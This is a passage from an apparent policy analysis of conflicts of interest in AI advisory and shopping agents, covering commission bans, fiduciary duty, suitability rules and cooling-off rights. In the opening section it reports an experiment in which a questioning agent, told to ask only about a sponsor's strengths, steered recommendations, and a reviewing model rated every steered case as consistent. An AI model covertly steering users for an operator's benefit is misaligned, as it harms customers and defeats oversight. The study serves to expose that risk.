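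Telling an agent whom it works for may bias it, even without a suggestion about what to recommend. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied the party for whom a shopping agent acts. The subtitle of Wadi and Ma's paper, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), attributes the resulting sponsorship bias to the agent's role. If that carries over to finance, a bank that begins its instructions with "you work for the bank" may tilt the advice without mentioning any fund.

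Li's experiment shows how a conflict of interest can persist even when the ranking is neutral. One model asked a simulated shopper a question, and a separate recommender, which received no information about sponsorship, chose between two products based on the answer. In one example, two shoppers answered that comfort mattered more to them than battery life, and the recommender chose the comfortable headphones for both. That was the right choice for one shopper, but the other cared most about a feature the question left out, and the rival pair was much better on that feature.

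When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, compared with 40% after neutral questions. Twelve shoppers ended up worse off and none better off. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's interest but told the questioner to stay helpful, had no effect. A reviewing model checked 20 of the steered recommendations and rated all of them consistent with the shopper's answer. The shoppers and their preferences were artificial, so the experiment shows that this kind of steering can happen but doesn't show how common it is. The bank's agent could steer customers in a similar way by asking whether they prefer "professional management" or "just following the market", and never asking about fees. To neutralise the conflict, the bank would have to check the agent's questions as well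 as its formula.

### Banning the payment

Britain has banned commission on investment advice since the end of 2012. Under the reform, known as the Retail Distribution Review, an adviser who recommends an investment product to an ordinary customer may not take payment for the advice from the product's provider. The adviser instead charges the customer a fee, which can come out of the investment. The ban does not cover mortgages or plain life insurance, and brokers still earn commission on both.

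Europe Economics, a consultancy, reviewed the results for the FCA in 2014. It found that sales had shifted from products that used to pay high commission towards those that had paid little or none, which is good evidence that commission had been influencing advisers' choices. Product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commission, although some customers paid more for the advice itself.

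Critics usually complain that the ban widened the advice gap, the number of people who would benefit from advice but can't get it at a price they will pay. Adviser numbers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later. A government-backed review in 2016 found that 32% of advice firms wanted new clients to have more than £100,000, up from 13% in 2013. About two-thirds of investment products were sold without advice, compared with around 40% before the ban.

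The ban probably priced some people out of advice, because a fee of several hundred pounds deters customers who never noticed the commission. Nobody can say how many, because the same reform raised the qualifications that advisers needed, several large banks were leaving the business after expensive mis-selling scandals, and online platforms were making it easier to invest without help. In FCA surveys, the share of adults who had taken regulated advice in the previous year rose from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020, which doesn't suggest that the ban was still shrinking the market. Some of the lost advice also had little value, because advisers had simply recommended whatever paid them most.

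A ban on commission should threaten access to advice less when the adviser is an AI agent. Human advice is expensive mainly because it takes hours of a qualified person's time, while a conversation with an agent costs very little. Firms would still have to find customers and pay for mistakes. Investec, a British-South African bank, closed its automated investment service in 2019, within two years of launching it, and blamed low demand.

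The British ban would barely reduce the bank's conflict of interest, because the bank owns the 1.2% fund and profits from it directly rather than through payments from an outside provider. FCA rules stop such a firm from offering artificially cheap advice and recovering the cost through the product, but they still allow it to earn far more when customers choose its own fund. St James's Place, one of Britain's largest wealth managers, built its business on advisers who recommend its own range. The ban also does not cover general-purpose chatbots as long as they stay outside the regulatory perimeter, so an operator could collect a referral fee on a fund where an authorised adviser could not.

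The European Union has only a partial ban. Since 2018 its investment rules have barred advisers who call themselves independent, and firms that manage customers' portfolios, from keeping commissions and other inducements. Other advisers may keep a commission if they disclose it, it improves the quality of the service, and it doesn't prevent them from acting in the customer's best interest. Banks dominate the sale of funds in much of Europe, and most don't claim to be independent. The Netherlands introduced a broader ban of its own at about the same time as Britain.

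The European Commission considered a full ban on inducements in 2023. Its financial-services commissioner, Mairead McGuinness, had cited research that products with inducements cost about 35% more on average than products without them. Part of that difference pays for advice, which buyers of the cheaper products may pay for separately. Banks, insurers and governments including Germany's strongly opposed a full ban, and the Commission proposed banning inducements only on sales without advice. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states dropped this narrower ban from the deal they reached in December 2025. Under the deal, inducements must bring customers a tangible benefit, and firms must show the cost of inducements separately. Member states will need time to put the deal into national law, so firms still work under the 2018 test.

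That test works poorly for AI agents. A bank whose agent steers customers to the bank's own fund could still truthfully say that commission improves the service, because the commission pays for the agent to answer questions at any hour.

### Imposing loyalty

A fiduciary duty requires advice to serve the client's interest, however the adviser is paid. It can therefore cover the profit a firm makes from recommending its own funds, which a commission ban misses. But the duty is strict only if the law limits what a client's informed consent can excuse.

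The best evidence on the effects of a fiduciary duty comes from annuities, insurance products that provide a retirement income. Brokers often earn more for selling annuities that cost the buyer more. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have held brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. The economists Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that sales of expensive variable annuities fell by 52% once the rule seemed likely, partly because insurers offered more low-cost versions. They estimated that investors were better off overall. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018. Another group of economists found that buyers of deferred annuities got risk-adjusted returns about 0.25 percentage points a year higher in American states whose courts treat brokers as fiduciaries than in states whose courts don't.

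Several scholars now want to extend fiduciary duty to AI. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, starts from the developer's power over an assistant's users. The developer controls what the assistant remembers, how it behaves and what its training rewards, while users can't inspect any of this and come to rely on it. Employers also have power over their staff without being fiduciaries, so Lange bases the duty on an undertaking as well as on power. Lange argues that a company that designs an assistant to seem attentive to the user's interests has, in effect, promised to serve them, and that a disclaimer in the small print shouldn't release the company from that promise.

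On this account, the bank would breach its duty of loyalty by rewarding its agent for selling house funds, even towards a customer who received good advice. Under an order of remedies that Lange adapts from fiduciary law, the company should first try to eliminate the conflict, then try to neutralise it, and stop providing the service if it can do neither. The duty falls on whoever controls the relevant decision. A developer that chose the training objective would answer for that choice, and a bank that monitored and updated the agent would answer for the monitoring and updates.

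Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, similarly concludes that a conversational agent that presents itself as an adviser should carry an adviser's responsibilities. Erickson replies to the objection that a tool can't owe anybody loyalty by saying that the companies behind it can. But Erickson would let an agent deal with some conflicts by disclosing them. For example, an assistant that took money from payday lenders would have to say so when someone asked about small-business loans. Disclosure looks too weak for an expensive loan, given how little the sponsorship labels changed in the bookshop experiment.

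The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a harder objection in 2019, against an earlier proposal to treat social-media companies as fiduciaries for their users' data. Directors of an American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and a company that makes its money from advertising can't easily be loyal to its users as well. Owens and Law treat divided loyalty as a reason to impose the duty, and compare it to an estate agent who can't represent both the buyer and the seller. But many American states allow estate agents to do this if both sides consent, which shows how easily a duty of loyalty can be weakened in practice.

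Investment advisers are often companies with shareholders too, and they are expected to pursue profit within the limits of their legal duty to clients. The bank could operate under such a limit. A company whose assistant gets its main income from sellers would have to change its business, or at least stop taking that income on any subject where the assistant gives advice.

The other common complaint is that "the user's best interest" is vague. Its meaning is fairly clear when two funds differ mainly in price, but much less clear when someone asks which career to choose or whether to buy a vape. Lange answers that all the duties apply once a company has given its undertaking, but they require more of a companion app than of a productivity tool. Courts could work this out case by case, as they have for trustees, but developers would wait years for the answers. A legislature could start with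 paid recommendations about money, where regulators already know how to recognize disloyal advice.

On cost, Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices manage to bear fiduciary duties. They can because their clients, or their clients' insurers, pay them. A loyal AI agent needs a similar source of income. Betterment, already a fiduciary, charges about 0.25% a year for most portfolios, or $250 on the customer's $100,000. Adding the index fund's $200 brings the total to $450, which is still $750 less than the house fund costs in the first year. The same percentage would raise only $5 a year from someone with $2,000 to invest.

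## Requiring recommendations that fit the customer

An adviser who earns the same from every product can still recommend the wrong one. A customer who needs $100,000 for a house next spring shouldn't put it in shares, no matter how low the fee is or who receives it. Regulators therefore set standards for recommendations as well as for advisers' pay.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, sets out brokers' basic suitability duty in its rule *2111. Suitability*. Since June 2020 the rule has not applied where Regulation Best Interest does, so it now mainly protects customers such as charities and small companies. Individuals who invest their own money get the stricter "care obligation" of Regulation Best Interest. In the EU, advisers must apply the suitability test in MiFID II, the main European law on investment firms. Britain's Consumer Duty is broader than any of these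 because it covers nearly everything an authorised firm does for retail customers, including sales without advice.

### The steps of an assessment

A broker who recommends a product without understanding its risks and rewards breaks Rule 2111, even if the product happens to suit the buyer. Regulation Best Interest requires the broker to understand the product's costs as well. According to the SEC's 2023 *Staff Bulletin*, human brokers can't leave this to whoever drew up the firm's approved list. The bulletin has no legal force but explains how the agency's staff read the duty. A bank with an AI agent would have to test whether the agent describes both funds correctly, and repeat the test whenever the model or a fund changes.

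The adviser then has to learn about the customer. Both American rules list the same factors: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, and risk tolerance. MiFID II requires much the same information and, since 2022, the customer's sustainability preferences. Under Rule 2111, a firm may skip a factor only if it documents a specific reason for thinking the factor is irrelevant. If a customer won't answer, an EU firm must not make a recommendation, and the SEC's staff think an American firm should generally decline too. The staff also expect firms to notice contradictions in a customer's profile, such as conflicting objectives.

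The standards differ most on comparing alternatives. Rule 2111 doesn't mention it. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it called this comparison a key improvement on the old suitability duty, and its staff want the comparison to begin before the adviser has settled on a product. Looking at several share classes of one fund is not enough. MiFID II requires the firm to assess whether an equivalent product could meet the customer's needs, taking cost and complexity into account.

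Advisers must also give European customers a written report before the trade, explaining how the recommendation fits their objectives and circumstances. American brokers have no such duty, though the SEC's staff warn that a firm that keeps no notes may struggle to show that it complied.

Whether a firm must review its recommendations later depends largely on what it has agreed to do. The text in the eCFR requires a broker to meet the standard "at the time the recommendation is made", while an investment adviser with a continuing relationship has to keep the customer's profile up to date. An EU firm that offers periodic assessments must carry them out at least once a year. Under Rule 2111, an explicit recommendation to hold a security counts as a new recommendation, so an AI agent that answers "yes, keep it" whenever a customer asks about a fund could make dozens of new recommendations a year.

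| | Rule 2111 | Regulation Best Interest | MiFID II | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A recommendation outside Regulation Best Interest | A broker's recommendation to an individual | Personal advice or portfolio management | Almost any retail business by an authorised firm |
| What the firm must achieve | A suitable recommendation | A recommendation in the customer's best interest | A suitable recommendation | Good outcomes for customers |
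| Cheaper alternatives | No express duty to compare | The firm generally should compare them | The firm must assess equivalent products | The price must be reasonable for the benefits |
| Reasons in writing | No | No | Yes, before the trade | No general duty |
| Later review | Only if the firm recommends again | Only if the firm has agreed to it | Yearly, if the firm offers it | The firm must monitor customers' outcomes |

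### Whether the bank could justify its own fund

The earlier sums for the bank's two funds assumed growth of 5% a year. At 6% before charges, $100,000 becomes, after twenty years,

index fund: $100,000 × (1.06 − 0.002)²⁰ ≈ $308,800

house fund: $100,000 × (1.06 − 0.012)²⁰ ≈ $255,400.

The gap is now about $53,400, because a percentage fee takes more from a larger balance. To catch up, the house fund would have to grow by 7% every year before charges while the index fund grew by 6%.

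Under Rule 2111, the bank might be allowed to recommend the house fund to a charity, since both funds would be suitable. But FINRA interprets the rule as requiring brokers to act in the customer's best interests, so a broker who chose the house fund only for the money would likely violate it. An AI agent's written instructions could be evidence of that motive.

Regulation Best Interest gives the bank's individual customer a much better case. The SEC's staff say that brokers must always consider cost, though they don't always have to recommend the cheapest product. A broker who recommends the more expensive of two funds should consider whether the cheaper one would do the same job, and here it would. That could change if the customer wanted something that only the house fund offered. For example, someone who refuses to own tobacco shares might reasonably pay more for a fund that excludes them.

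The bank could try to avoid the comparison by removing the index fund from its catalogue. Under the staff bulletin, a firm can't use a limited menu to justify a recommendation that isn't in the customer's best interest, and it must recommend nothing if nothing on the menu qualifies. But the bulletin also describes alternatives as products available through the firm. A bank that sold only its own fund could argue that paying a 1.2% fee is still better for the customer than leaving $100,000 in an account that pays nothing. That argument might succeed, so a bank might be able to get around the strictest of the American rules for brokers by limiting what it sells.

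MiFID II leads to a similar result. An adviser would find it hard to write an honest report explaining why the customer should pay six times as much for an equivalent fund, but a bank that advises only on its own range has less to compare. The December 2025 deal on retail investment would have tightened the European rules, but the European Parliament rejected the directive in November 2026. The file is now with the member states' governments, according to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) from EPRS, the Parliament's research service. According to Mulder (2026), in the openly opinionated newsletter *EU Friday*, a paper now in circulation would revive the directive without its comparisons between similar products or its value-for-money checks on the firms that sell them.

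In Britain, a personal recommendation has to meet suitability rules derived from MiFID II. The Consumer Duty would matter more if the bank's agent sold the house fund without recommending it. As the fund's maker, the bank must be able to show that 1.2% is a reasonable price for what customers get, and it must avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The duty doesn't require anyone to offer the cheapest fund or mention a competitor's, but it is the only one of the four standards that lets a regulator question the price even without a recommendation.

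### How human advisers have done

In 2008 the economists Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained mystery shoppers on nearly 300 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some shoppers said they had bought investments that had recently done well, and others said they owned a lot of their employer's shares, held cheap index funds or had only cash. Advisers tended to go along with buying recent winners, which generates business, and to talk shoppers out of index funds. They recommended actively managed funds, which charge more, in about half the visits and encouraged index funds in fewer than one in ten.

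The study is old and covers only first meetings in one city, but it remains the best evidence of what advisers do when a customer already has a good plan that earns the adviser nothing.

Stricter duties seem to help. Egan, Ge and Tang found a 52% fall in variable-annuity sales, which had been about five times as sensitive to the broker's financial interest as to the investor's. The fiduciary rule was only a proposal for much of the period when sales fell, so firms may have been reacting partly to the publicity.

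Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi made a cleaner comparison between brokers' sales of deferred annuities in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where only one state's courts treated brokers as fiduciaries. They found the gain of 0.25 percentage points a year mentioned earlier, and concluded that it came mainly from a constraint on bad advice rather than from compliance costs driving brokers out of business. For a customer in the house fund, that gain would be worth about $12,500 over twenty years, less than a quarter of the gap between the two funds.

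### How language models have done

General-purpose models give conventional financial advice. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for help with saving and investing, then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers for life. Nearly everyone would save more than $10,000 by age 30 and invest in diversified share funds, holding less in shares as they aged. The advice was cruder on job loss and retirement. People following it would cut spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings to draw on, and would spend too little in retirement.

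This compares well with the Boston advisers, who steered people away from cheap diversified funds, but those advisers had something to sell and GPT-5.2 didn't. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) provides a fairer comparison. It reports on a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models were more cautious than the professionals and responded less to differences between clients, though one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the professionals' overall pattern. The professionals showed signs of projecting their own tastes onto clients.

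The researchers estimated that £100,000 would grow in twenty years to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious model's. A human adviser's fee of 1% a year, the same size as the difference between the bank's two funds, cut the first figure to £190,300, removing almost all the advantage of the professionals' advice. These estimates depend on the returns the researchers assumed and can't show that the riskier portfolio was right for any particular client.

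#### Using what the customer says

A suitability assessment is supposed to weigh many facts, but models often rely on one. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models to recommend investments from a menu of 20 to 1,000 invented clients. They used statistics to work out which facts predicted the recommendations. The client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight across most models, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, spread the weight more evenly. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found nearly uniform advice across 21 countries. The models did not account for a household's debts and assets even when the request listed them.

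Human advisers have almost the opposite fault, in that they often give similar portfolios to very different clients, according to research cited in *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a comparison in which a model's advice reacted about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advice did. Such strong reactions are a problem because people don't know their own risk tolerance precisely. When an American survey asked the same households about theirs in 2007 and again in 2009, 41% chose a different one of the four answers the second time.

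Bakshi and colleagues gave seven current models both answers from 800 of those households, leaving every other fact unchanged. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by at most about 4 points. The effect was largest for people under 40. Telling the models to act in the client's best interest made almost no difference, so copying the care obligation into a model's instructions may not be enough to meet it.

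Some movement is right, because people's attitudes do change, and the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. The researchers estimated how far an adviser should trust a new answer with a formula from the theory of psychological tests:

weight on the new answer = (*ρ* − *R*²) ÷ (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

Here *ρ* is the correlation between people's two answers, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other facts can predict. On this view, when a customer's answer moves one step up the scale, the adviser should assume their real attitude has moved a third of a step. The models reacted two to three times as strongly as this would justify. The excess is much smaller if more of the change in answers was genuine.

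#### Asking before answering

The same researchers tried two remedies on cases where the customer's answer differed by one step from an earlier one. They either warned the model that such answers are unreliable or had it ask the customer one question about the change.

| What happened before the advice | Shift in stocks after a mistaken answer | Response kept when the change was real |
|---|---|---|
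| Nothing | 33.5 points | 100% |
| The model got a warning | 17.8 points | 52% |
| The customer got one question | 1.9 points | 112% |

In the main test, the warning also had the side effect of raising the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for customers who had said they would take no financial risk at all. Asking the question worked far better, but the researchers supplied it, and the customers' replies were scripted and perfectly clear. A real agent has to recognize by itself when it needs to ask.

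Ordinary requests leave out much of what an adviser needs to know. MIT Sloan gives the example of someone who asks where to invest $50 and then $25 a month, without mentioning debts or what the money is for. Under any of the suitability rules, an adviser would have to find out before naming a fund. In most of these tests, the model answered without asking. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study with 64 participants, models did interview people first. They often matched human advisers at drawing out preferences but struggled when a person's wishes conflicted.

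#### Flattery and favourite products

Participants in that study also preferred an outgoing adviser to a more reserved one, even though the outgoing one gave worse advice. A bank that tuned its agent to please customers could therefore raise satisfaction scores while making the advice worse.

There is little direct evidence on whether models flatter customers about their existing plans. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice would have changed most people's behaviour for the better, which is evidence against the fear that a chatbot will approve whatever people already do. But their respondents were asking for help, so the result may not apply to customers who want approval, such as someone who announces that they have put everything into last year's best technology fund. Researchers could test this with the Boston study's method, by describing the same customer with several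 different starting portfolios and seeing which ones the agent defends.

Models also differ in how much risk they recommend by default. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that, without details about the investor, GPT leaned towards moderately aggressive investments and Llama towards cautious ones, while Gemini was moderate and very consistent. A bank that earns more from share funds than from savings accounts could tilt its advice towards those funds by choosing a model that recommends riskier investments, without writing any instructions.

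These tests all measure how well an agent advises when its operator has no product to promote. A bank's customers would probably get advice no better than this. The flight-booking experiments better show how agents behave when their instructions mention a sponsor.

### What carries over to an AI agent

An AI agent could follow the written parts of a suitability assessment more faithfully than most people do. It can ask every customer about debts at no extra cost, compare every fund on the menu, and produce a European-style report for an American customer who has no right to one. Rule 2111 already covers excessive trading, since a broker can suggest ten trades that each look sensible but together mainly generate fees. An agent that proposed a small change every week could do the same damage. The bank could use software to check for this by calculating the customer's total trading costs before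 each suggestion.

American law asks for a "reasonable basis to believe" that the recommendation fits the customer. The SEC's staff treat compliance as an objective question about the facts of the recommendation and the customer, so the standard does not seem to require a human mind. The bank itself needs the reasonable basis, and it can get it from evidence about how its agent behaves with similar customers, though a few impressive conversations would not be enough. Given what Bakshi and colleagues found, the bank should also know what its agent recommends when a customer gives a slightly different answer.

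Professional judgement is harder to replace. The rules let the adviser decide how much weight to give each factor, because no formula settles how a customer should balance a mortgage against a pension. The King's researchers favour having AI draft the advice and a qualified person challenge or override it. Human review makes sense for the complex and risky products to which the SEC's staff apply "heightened scrutiny", such as leveraged funds. It would add cost without much benefit when the choice is between two funds that differ mainly in price. A fixed rule to show the cheaper fund first would help the customer more in that case.

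The biggest problem is deciding when the agent has made a recommendation. Suppose a customer asks on Monday how share funds work, and on Wednesday the agent mentions that many people near retirement like the house fund. On Friday the customer asks whether that fund would be all right, and the agent says yes. Each message looks harmless. FINRA has never defined "recommendation" and decides from the facts and circumstances. Rule 2111 helps a little, because its exemption for general education doesn't apply if the material recommends a particular security "standing alone or in combination with other communications". On that reading, the three messages together are a recommendation.

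A bank could create a clear moment by stopping the conversation before any order. The app would show the facts it holds about the customer, both funds with their costs, and the reason for the recommendation, and let the customer correct any mistakes. Regulators could reasonably require this. The checkpoint would catch a wrong age or a forgotten loan. But by Friday the customer has largely made up their mind, so the bank would also have to assess what its agent said on Wednesday.

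A long conversation also gives the bank more information to act on. The SEC's staff expect a broker to update a customer's profile when the firm has reason to know that something has changed, such as a divorce or a new baby. A human broker may never hear about the baby, but a customer who discusses nursery fees with the bank's agent in March has told the bank, and the agent should take that into account before recommending a fund in April. If the bank keeps everyday banking conversations from its investment agent, perhaps for good privacy reasons, the agent should ask whether anything has changed.

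### A lighter duty for shopping agents

A full suitability duty on Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, would waste shoppers' time by making them answer nine questions about their circumstances before buying a toaster. It would also give Walmart a legal excuse to collect their personal data.

Sales law already contains a limited duty similar to suitability. In most American states, a seller implicitly promises that goods will suit the buyer's purpose if the seller knows that purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. British consumers have a similar right when they have told the trader their purpose. If a shopper tells a merchant's agent that they need a tent for camping in snow and it recommends a summer tent, the shopper should have a claim. American sellers can often disclaim the promise in their terms, but British traders can't do so with consumers.

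A lighter duty for retail agents could build on this. The agent would have to respect whatever the user has said about purpose, budget and safety, and the merchant could not disclaim responsibility for that. Beyond respecting the budget, a merchant's own agent would have no duty on price, so it could recommend an expensive tent that works without mentioning a cheaper one. An assistant or buying agent that offers to find the best tent should have to compare tents on the user's criteria, because it has promised a comparison. The duty should be closer to the financial one for products that are expensive, hard to judge or dangerous for some buyers, such as credit or medical devices.

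The old sales rule protects buyers who mention their purpose, so a merchant could avoid liability by training its agent not to ask. That gap would matter more with AI agents, so the lighter duty should require the agent to ask whenever a product is well known to fail for some buyers and the agent can't tell whether this user is one of them. For the tent, one question about the weather would be enough.

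## Giving buyers time to cancel and a person to ask

Suppose the customer accepts the bank's 1.2% fund in a chat on a Friday night. By Monday, after talking to a friend who owns an index fund, they want to cancel. Many buyers have a cooling-off period, a fixed time after a sale in which they may cancel without giving a reason, and some can insist on speaking to a person. However, most of these rights don't cover funds, and people seldom use the right to cancel even when they have it.

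### Why the law allows second thoughts

Britain introduced a cooling-off period for hire purchase in 1964, and Michigan passed its own law a year later, as Sovern recounts in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014). Many of the early American laws dealt with door-to-door sellers. A householder can't easily walk away from a seller in the living room, as they could in a shop, and may buy something just to make the seller leave. Once the seller has gone, the pressure fades and the buyer can decide whether they want the product.

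A cooling-off period also gives the buyer time to learn more, for instance by comparing prices, reading the contract or trying out the goods. If enough buyers cancel, high-pressure selling becomes unprofitable, which protects people who would never have cancelled.

### The main rights to cancel

| Kind of sale | Time to cancel | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at the buyer's home or a temporary site (FTC rule) | Until midnight on the third business day | Home sales under $25 and temporary-site sales under $130; sales made entirely online, by mail or by phone |
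| Online and phone sales of goods and ordinary services (EU and UK) | 14 days, counted from delivery for goods | Perishable or custom-made goods; some downloads and completed services |
| Financial services sold at a distance (EU) | 14 days, or 30 for personal pensions | Products whose price follows the market, including funds |
| Life insurance (US states and EU) | Usually 10 to 30 days | Some short policies |
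| Life insurance and personal pensions (UK) | 30 days | Some short policies |
| Subscriptions (UK, under a 2024 Act) | 14 days at the start, and again after certain renewals | Financial services and utilities, among others |

The American three-day rule doesn't apply to a sale made in an online chat. An FTC consumer leaflet (2019) lists sales "made entirely online, or by mail or telephone" among the exceptions. Someone who buys a water filter at the kitchen table can therefore cancel if they bought it from a visiting salesperson, but not if they bought it by typing to an AI agent, unless state law or the seller's returns policy lets them. The rule also leaves out securities sold by registered brokers, so it wouldn't cover the bank's fund even if a human sold it in the customer's home.

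The European and British rights for distance sales need no adjustment for AI agents, because they apply whenever buyer and seller don't meet. In Britain, an agent that offers a specific product at a specific price must also mention any right to cancel, according to *AI shopping agents*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives British subscribers 14 days to cancel at the start, and another 14 when a free or discounted trial becomes a paid subscription or when the contract renews for a year or more. By then they have used the product and know whether they want it. The government postponed these rules, which it first planned to start in spring 2026, so a business should check which are in force.

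### The EU's withdrawal button and right to a person

Since 19 June 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) has required anyone who sells through a website or app to provide a way to cancel there. It must be clearly labelled, with words such as "withdraw from contract here", and stay visible throughout the withdrawal period. The buyer identifies the contract and presses a second button to confirm, and the seller sends a receipt showing the date and time. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that this duty covers every distance contract with a right of withdrawal, not only financial ones. A seller probably couldn't comply by making customers ask its AI agent to cancel, since the agent might try to talk them out of it.

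The directive also requires that, after a fast sale of financial services, the firm remind the customer of the right to withdraw. A firm that gives the customer the terms less than a day before the contract binds them must send this reminder between one and seven days after the sale. An AI agent can take someone from a first question to a contract in ten minutes, so many of its sales will require the reminder.

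In the European Union, customers who deal with an online tool, such as a chatbot or robo-adviser, can also ask for a human before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards. The EU says the help should be free and available during the firm's business hours.

Neither the withdrawal right nor the right to a human seems to apply to the bank's fund. Funds have no withdrawal period because their price moves with the market. The right to a human is part of the directive's rules on explaining products, which do not apply where another EU law has its own rules on this, as MiFID II does for investments. Under this directive, a customer could therefore insist on a human before opening a savings account but not before investing $100,000.

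A ban on manipulative interfaces has no such exception. Member states must act against at least one of three practices: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking customers to reconsider a choice, and making a service harder to leave than to join. A country that acts against repeated requests could stop an agent from raising the house fund again after the customer has said no, but another country may have chosen a different practice.

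### California's fifteen-minute rule

California will give customers a broader right to speak to a person from 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) includes the text of the law, which requires a business with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to let customers ask for a person during business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. An earlier version of the bill allowed only five minutes.

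The law covers chatbots that serve "prospective and existing customers" in connection with a sale, so it should apply to a large bank's agent recommending a fund. It may not help users of a general-purpose chatbot, because its definition of services excludes any service with a free version. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under this law. Those penalties are small for a large company unless prosecutors count each customer separately. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that software suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are nevertheless responding by building the handover into their AI products.

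Neither law requires the person to be impartial. A salesperson who earns a commission on the house fund would satisfy both, so the bank should pass these customers to someone whose pay doesn't depend on what they choose. Neither law expressly requires the AI agent to wait, so an agent selling at midnight could take the order while the customer was waiting for an appointment the next day. A sensible rule would require the agent to hold the order until the customer had spoken to the person or withdrawn the request.

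### Leaving a subscription

Cancelling within a cooling-off period undoes a sale, whereas cancelling a subscription usually only stops future payments. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions as easy to cancel as to sign up for. The Eighth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, vacated the rule on 8 July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect.

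The court objected to the FTC's procedure. An agency judge had found that the rule would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year, so the FTC had to publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives, but it did not. The court stressed that it was not endorsing unfair subscription practices, according to DLA Piper (2025).

The decision revived a 1973 rule that covers only "prenotification" plans, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. Under such a plan, a book club might announce each month's book and send it unless the member refuses. The FTC can still use the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case under that Act about its Prime subscription,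 and the FTC has also sued Uber.

The agency is also trying again, and asked for comments on a new rule by 13 April 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). The law firm BCLP expects the process to take years. New York City already has a rule requiring subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start, which took effect on 1 October (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026). It is the first such rule from an American city, according to Bhat's *New York City Makes It Easy to Cancel Subscriptions* (2026).

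Before reusing its old rule, the FTC should change it so that customers can always cancel with a plain button, however they signed up. The rule barred companies from making customers talk to a chatbot to cancel, unless they had used one to sign up. That exception, which seemed fair when chatbots mostly answered simple questions, would let a company use a persuasive agent to sell someone a subscription and then require them to argue with the same agent to cancel.

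### How few buyers cancel

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants called 1,875 American businesses, mainly home-improvement contractors, and 200 answered questions. Of the 155 that gave buyers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said that no buyers ever cancelled within three days, and nearly three-quarters said that at most 2% did. But only about one in ten businesses took part, and they may have been the better-behaved ones, whose customers had less to regret.

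The right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. In an interview with Marketplace (2024), Sovern said that sellers may have responded to cooling-off periods by offering better deals. Even an unused right might help buyers when they choose, since people in the lottery experiments on disclosure resisted bad advice more easily when they could change their minds later. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered a question about cost said the right had cost them little or nothing.

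Many buyers are also happy with what they bought, or don't yet know enough to be unhappy. In 1981 researchers working for the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 consumers, including many who had bought from door-to-door sellers or at sales parties. None had used the three-day rule. Most were very satisfied, but about 82% of buyers had not received their goods when the three days ended. A cancellation period that ends before the product arrives gives buyers time to calm down but little chance to judge the product.

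Some buyers don't know that they can cancel. Among sellers who gave only a written notice of the right to cancel, 53% told Sovern's team that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". The sellers chose whether to mention it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

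Buyers also become attached to things quickly. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar. About nine in ten refused to swap, although nobody had chosen their item. People also tend to grow more confident in a decision once they have made it.

An Australian experiment shows how strong inertia can be. According to Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016), nobody who could cancel during a cooling-off period did so, and nobody who had to get in touch to confirm a choice did so either. But when the researchers contacted people and asked them to confirm, 30% switched to the alternative. The centre, a campaigning group, commissioned the research, and its brief doesn't give the number of participants, so the exact percentage deserves less weight than the contrast between waiting for people to act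 and asking them.

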